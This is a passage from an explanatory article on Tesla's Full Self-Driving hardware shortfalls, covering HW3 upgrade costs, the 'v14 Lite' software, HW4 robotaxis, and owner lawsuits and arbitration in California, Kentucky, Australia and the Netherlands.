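A transfer could be worth a lot, because Tesla charged as much as $15,000 for FSD. It may be worth most where Tesla has stopped selling the package outright, as Taneja said it had in some markets early in 2026. But owners benefit only if they buy another Tesla, so those who want to keep their car, or can't afford a new one, get nothing from either offer. A retrofit would put the missing hardware into the car they already have.

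### v14 Lite

Software is the only remedy that has reached owners. Elluswamy announced in April that Tesla would release a distilled version of V14 for HW3 by the end of June. Engineers distil a large network by training a smaller one to imitate it. The smaller network keeps much of the large one's behaviour but has far fewer weights to read from memory. He said HW3 cars could start a drive from park and would have "basically" all the features of V14 on HW4. By the July earnings call, Tesla had begun shipping the distilled version as "v14 Lite".

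The software improves the car but remains Supervised FSD, which is not what buyers paid for. Reports of problems followed within weeks. *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in August an owner said version 14.1 Lite had driven over a log at 32 miles an hour without stopping. Lambert's October article includes an image labelled as HW3 overheating with v14 Lite.

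Neither report shows how common the problem is. The full V14 on HW4 might have hit the log too, and only a comparison over many miles would show how much ability the smaller network lost. Overheating would be a different problem, because it would suggest that Tesla is running the old computer close to its limits even with the reduced software.

### How many cars, and at what cost

Electrek and IT之家 both estimate that about 4 million cars have HW3. Tesla promised a free upgrade only for cars whose owners bought FSD, and it has not published how many of those there are.

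The closest figure is for Tesla's whole fleet, in which about 12 percent of cars had paid FSD in October 2025, according to VectorShift. If the same share held for HW3, about 480,000 HW3 cars would have it. That estimate could be much too high or too low, because the 12 percent includes people who subscribe to FSD monthly, to whom Musk promised nothing, and owners of older cars may have bought the package more or less often than others.

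Tesla hasn't said what a retrofit would cost either. Each $1,000 spent per car would total about $480 million for those 480,000 cars, or $4 billion for all 4 million. New cameras and the labour to fit them could bring the cost to several thousand dollars per car. This may explain why Musk was relieved in 2025 that few people had bought FSD, and why Tesla prefers to offer discounts on new cars, which bring in a sale.

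### Where Hardware 4 stands

HW4 has got further than any of its predecessors. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) records the launch of unsupervised robotaxi rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, and *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) reports that the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida by December. The fleet was small, at least in the summer, when an analyst on the July call cited media reports of dozens of vehicles rather than hundreds. Elluswamy answered that the number of unsupervised miles was a better measure.

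These Level 4 robotaxis are good evidence that HW4 can run unsupervised software in places Tesla has prepared for. Customers also drive elsewhere, and Musk said in April that Tesla would release Unsupervised FSD to them gradually, as it confirmed that each area was safe.

Tesla has repeatedly pushed back the expected date for that release. In January 2025 Musk expected Unsupervised FSD in many American cities that year and nationwide in 2026. In April 2026 he guessed that it would reach customers' cars in the fourth quarter. In October Elluswamy said "somewhere around Q2 next year", with version 15 of the software. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that the supervised version requires an active driver and "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

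Musk has said that version 15 will run on HW4. Electrek (2026) is less sure that HW4 will be enough in the longer run, because Tesla is planning a revised computer, AI4 Plus, that would double the memory from 32 to 64 gigabytes and raise the bandwidth. The plan alone doesn't show that HW4 will fall short, since a carmaker may improve a computer that already works. In April 2026, on the call on which he gave up on HW3, Musk described Tesla's cars as "all autonomy-ready", but customers with HW4 are still waiting for the software that would show whether he is right.

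## The owners' lawsuit in California and other claims for redress

Some owners have gone to court rather than wait for a retrofit. In the main American case, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, Thomas LoSavio is suing Tesla for fraud, negligence and breaches of California's consumer laws. He paid $8,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and FSD in early 2017. In August 2025 Rita Lin, a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed LoSavio to sue on behalf of several thousand other buyers. An appeals court reversed that decision in October 2026. Both rulings concerned whether the buyers could sue as a group, and neither decided whether Tesla had misled anyone.

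### From five plaintiffs to one

LoSavio and four other owners sued Tesla in September 2022, and the court combined their cases. In November, Tesla asked the court to dismiss them. Teslarati quotes Tesla's argument that the owners knew when they bought their cars that the vehicles "were not completely autonomous", and that further progress depended on software development and regulatory approval. In the same motion, Tesla (2022) argued that everyone except LoSavio had agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court.

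InsideEVs' *judge orders tesla owners towards arbitration* reports that Judge Haywood Gilliam, who had the case at the time, sent the four owners to arbitration and dismissed the claim of the fifth, LoSavio, because he had waited too long to sue. LoSavio filed an amended complaint, and in May 2024 the court dismissed his warranty claims but let his fraud, negligence and consumer-law claims continue. Those claims could rest on Tesla's statement that its cars had the necessary hardware, which the court calls the Hardware Statement, and on Musk's prediction of a drive across the country.

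### Why Lin let buyers sue together

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of many. A federal judge may certify a class that seeks money only if the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between members. California's consumer laws make this easier, because the test is whether a claim would mislead a reasonable consumer. If the claim was important and reached the whole class, a court can infer that people relied on it. LoSavio therefore didn't have to prove what each buyer was thinking, but he had to show that almost all of them had come across the claim.

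Plaintiffs usually show this with a product label, which every buyer gets, or with an advertising campaign so large that hardly anyone could miss it. Tesla had no such campaign. It doesn't buy television or magazine advertising, and it sells cars only through its own website and stores. Lin thought this strengthened LoSavio's case, because buyers had few other sources of information. The Autopilot page was Tesla's main source of detailed information about FSD, and the Hardware Statement was on it from October 2016 until August 2024. Lin inferred that almost everyone spending thousands of dollars on the package would read Tesla's description first.

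Tesla responded that of the more than 11 million people who visited its website in December 2019, only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page. Lin replied that most visitors were not there to buy FSD. She also noted that the data excluded visitors with ad blockers, as well as the Model S and Model X pages, which had carried the claim at times. She was right to reject the share of all visitors as a measure. The relevant figure is the share of FSD buyers who read the claim, which neither side had measured. The 14,000 could have included nearly all of that month's FSD buyers or only a minority.

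The cross-country prediction failed the same test. Musk had made it once at a press conference and three times on Twitter, where the 2017 version drew only about 300 engagements. LoSavio had no evidence that it was ever on Tesla's website. He pointed to the video of a Tesla driving itself, but nobody in the video promises a trip across the country within a year.

Tesla also objected that class members had different hardware, so the Hardware Statement might be false for some and true for others. Lin accepted the view of LoSavio's engineering expert, Vince Socci, that all versions shared weaknesses, such as sensors that perform poorly in bad weather. On this theory, the cars lacked the mix of sensors, including lidar, that a high level of autonomy requires. Tesla offered no expert to rebut Socci.

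That theory looks weaker now that Tesla runs robotaxis with HW4 and no lidar, though only in limited areas. Also, the faults Musk has since described in HW3 are in parts that Tesla changed for HW4, so Tesla could now more easily argue that the versions need separate proof.

### Who was in the classes

Tesla introduced its arbitration agreement in May 2017. Customers could opt out by sending a letter, within 30 days of signing in the version Tesla used in 2020. Lin certified two classes of people who had paid for FSD, either outright or by subscription, and who had bought or leased their car in California or now lived there:

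- The Pre-Arbitration Class paid between 20 October 2016 and 19 May 2017.
- The Arbitration Opt-Out Class paid between 19 May 2017 and 31 July 2024 and had opted out of arbitration.

Lin excluded people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because LoSavio had not shown that the Hardware Statement mattered to them. Owners who had bought neither package were also not included. The most important exclusion was of FSD buyers who had not sent Tesla a letter in time.

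The court blacked out the class sizes in its public version of the order, but they appear in FindLaw's copy. The first class had at least 3,595 buyers and the second at least 212. The second class covers seven years and the first only seven months, so evidently very few customers opted out.

The case was mostly about HW2, since about 94 percent of the buyers counted had paid before Tesla introduced HW2.5. People who bought a new car with HW3 could only be in the much smaller second class, so even a complete victory would have brought refunds to very few of them.

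### Refunds and an injunction

Under California law, a misled customer can recover the difference between the price and the value of what they received. LoSavio's side argues that FSD buyers received nothing of value, since Tesla delivered no features that it could plausibly market as safe, reliable self-driving. If so, the damages would be a full refund. Lin ruled that a court could decide for all class members at once whether FSD was worthless, but did not decide that question.

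Tesla would probably have had to pay only a modest amount if it had lost. If the 3,595 early buyers had each paid $3,000 for FSD, as LoSavio did, and the other 212 had each paid $15,000, the highest price Tesla has charged, refunds would come to about $14 million. Adding the $5,000 that early buyers paid for Enhanced Autopilot would raise this to about $32 million. Ehsan (2026), in *Tesla Just Won in Court*, describes the lawsuit as massive and dangerous for Tesla, but also puts the company's value at $1.4 trillion. The greater danger was probably that a loss would encourage claims elsewhere.

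Supervised FSD is evidently worth something to many drivers, which makes a full refund hard to justify. Ehsan reports 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions in the second quarter of 2026. But Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *CPM Pursuing California Class Action Against Tesla for Allegedly Misleading the Public*, a page by LoSavio's lawyers, mentions owners with newer hardware whose cars ran red lights or steered into oncoming traffic. A monthly subscriber also knows what the software does today and can cancel, whereas LoSavio paid in advance for a car that would drive itself. A partial refund might fit these facts better than either side's position.

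Lin certified a third class to seek an injunction, a court order that would stop Tesla from making the Hardware Statement. This class consisted of members of the other two who would like to buy FSD in the future but can't rely on Tesla's advertising. LoSavio, one of its members, said he would be interested in buying the car and the technology again if he "could regain trust" in Tesla's statements. Since Tesla had removed the claim from its Autopilot page in 2024, an injunction would mainly have prevented the company from bringing it back.

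### Tesla's defences and the April 2026 admission

Tesla denies the claims. According to Electrek (2026), its main defence has long been that every car already had the hardware and that FSD was still developing. Tesla also relied on the warning on its website that FSD depended on software validation and regulatory approval. Lin did not think this warning contradicted the Hardware Statement, since a buyer can believe both that a car has the right hardware and that the software will arrive only after regulators approve it. Tesla's manuals call the system driver assistance, but they describe what the car can do now. A handful of customers testified that they had taken the claim as "mere puffery", or sales talk, but what mattered to Lin was how a reasonable consumer would take it.

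LoSavio used the warning against Tesla, with evidence that the company had not applied for approval in California. Buyers may therefore have blamed regulators for a delay that had technical causes. This also affects whether he sued in time. He filed the case more than five years after paying, but says he discovered the alleged fraud only in April 2022. The time limit can start when a customer has reason to suspect a problem, and the law can stop a company from relying on the limit if its own statements kept the customer from suing. Lin thought a court could consider both points for the whole class together.

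Musk's admission in April 2026 that HW3 cannot drive unsupervised badly damages Tesla's main defence. Electrek wrote that it "detonated" Tesla's argument. The admission also damages the defence for HW2 cars, whose computers are much slower and so are unlikely to do what HW3 can't. For cars with HW4, Tesla can still argue that only the software is missing.

The admission is much less useful for what LoSavio must prove to show fraud, that Tesla knew the Hardware Statement was false, or negligent misrepresentation, that it had no reasonable grounds for believing it. Musk also said in April that Tesla had once thought HW3 would be capable enough, which helps Tesla on this point if it is true. HW3 did not exist in 2016, so what he said about it is weak evidence of what Tesla knew then. The admission helps the consumer-law claims most, because they depend on whether the Hardware Statement would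 mislead a reasonable buyer, whatever Tesla believed.

### The appeal

Tesla appealed the class ruling to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that there was no proof that all class members had seen the same statement (Chiem, 2026, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify Self-Driving False Ad Class*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, backed Tesla and warned that Lin's approach would raise costs for businesses and consumers. LoSavio's brief argued that the evidence supported "an inference of class exposure" (quoted in Mealey's, 2026, *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair 'Self-Driving' Claims*).

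On 16 October 2026 three appeal judges sided with Tesla, reversed the certification of all three classes and sent the case back to Lin. Buyers could complete a purchase without opening the Autopilot page, as Ehsan explains, so the plaintiffs could not show that everyone had seen the claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying that the panel "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances here".

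Lin had acknowledged that buyers could skip the page, so the disagreement was over how much a court may infer about people's behaviour. Her inference is plausible for most people spending thousands of dollars. The class needed it to hold for almost all of them, which is less certain, and a survey of FSD buyers could have helped.

The drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for such classes, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The case remains pending, and Lin does not appear to have set a trial date. If the October ruling stands, LoSavio can continue on his own behalf. Ehsan suggests that the plaintiffs could also propose a narrower class of buyers who can show they saw the claim. Few buyers can prove they read a web page in 2017, but Tesla's mailing list might help, since a November 2016 newsletter sent a version of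 the claim to current and prospective owners.

Other buyers can sue individually, though for most of them a lawyer would cost more than the refund. Small-claims courts avoid that problem, and Ian Jordan recovered the cost of his HW3 upgrade through one in Washington State.

### Arbitration

Most Americans who bought FSD from Tesla after May 2017 probably have to use arbitration. Andrew Kirtley, a lawyer for the original plaintiffs, said after Gilliam's ruling that he was ready to file thousands of arbitration cases. Consumer arbitration is usually private, so it is hard to know how often owners have won refunds. A decision for one owner also doesn't bind the arbitrator in another owner's case.

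Electrek reports that Tesla added the word "Supervised" to FSD contracts after owners had signed them. If so, an owner's original copy could be important evidence of what Tesla sold.

### A new suit built on the admission

David Waller, an owner from Kentucky, filed a proposed class action on 4 June 2026, six weeks after Musk's admission. According to Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Waller bought a Model S in June 2020 for $81,790, paid another $7,000 for FSD and opted out of arbitration a week later. He accuses Tesla of fraud, breach of warranty and violations of Kentucky's consumer law. According to Electrek, the proposed nationwide class consists of owners who also opted out, and it covers 27 states, not including California.

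Waller's case fits HW3 much better than LoSavio's. Waller bought his car while Tesla was fitting HW3, so Musk's words in April apply directly to it. The complaint also covers Hardware 1, which Tesla fitted before October 2016, but that part looks weak because Tesla made its claim only about new cars.

Waller's law firm, Migliaccio & Rathod, put the class at hundreds of thousands of people. This seems far too high for a class limited to owners who opted out, since LoSavio's side counted only 212 such buyers in California, Tesla's largest American market.

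Waller argues that the time limit for suing should run from April 2026, when Tesla "finally admitted the truth". Tesla can answer that five owners were already suing over FSD in 2022, and that Musk said in January 2025 that HW3 computers would need upgrading. Starting the clock in January 2025 would probably do Waller's case little harm, since he sued 16 months later, but starting it in 2022 might.

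The October ruling in LoSavio's case is another obstacle. The appeal judges did not publish it as a precedent, so it doesn't bind the court in Waller's case, but the same objection applies. Waller says he relied on Tesla's order page and on news articles, including about a dozen from Electrek. That is good evidence of what he read, but other buyers will have read different things.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has taken separate action over Tesla's marketing. Electrek reports that an administrative ruling in December 2025 found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading.

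### Australia and the Netherlands

Australian owners took legal action before the admission. OECD's *Tesla Faces Legal Action Over Misleading Full Self-Driving AI Sales in Australia* (2026) recorded several legal actions by March 2026, in which customers allege that Tesla sold them FSD for cars without the necessary hardware. According to Electrek, thousands of owners there are pursuing Tesla. A class action was before the federal court in spring 2026.

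In 2026 the Netherlands approved supervised FSD, but only the version for Tesla's latest hardware, according to the Miami Herald. Dutch owners of HW3 cars who had paid for FSD years earlier could not use even the supervised software that Americans had. One of them, who paid €68,000 for a Model 3 in 2019 and €6,400 for FSD, said he bought FSD "because I believed they would make it happen." He was organising other European owners to sue.

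ArenaEV describes a Dutch collective claim that goes further than the California case. The organisers are seeking refunds for FSD buyers, but they are also claiming for owners who never bought the package. They argue that every car older than HW4 lost value when its hardware turned out to be inadequate. Owners can estimate a payout by entering their registration details in an online calculator.

This second part is closer to the 2016 claim, which covered every new car, but the loss may be harder to calculate. An FSD buyer has a receipt showing what the package cost, while an owner who didn't buy it has to show how much less the car is worth because it will never drive itself.
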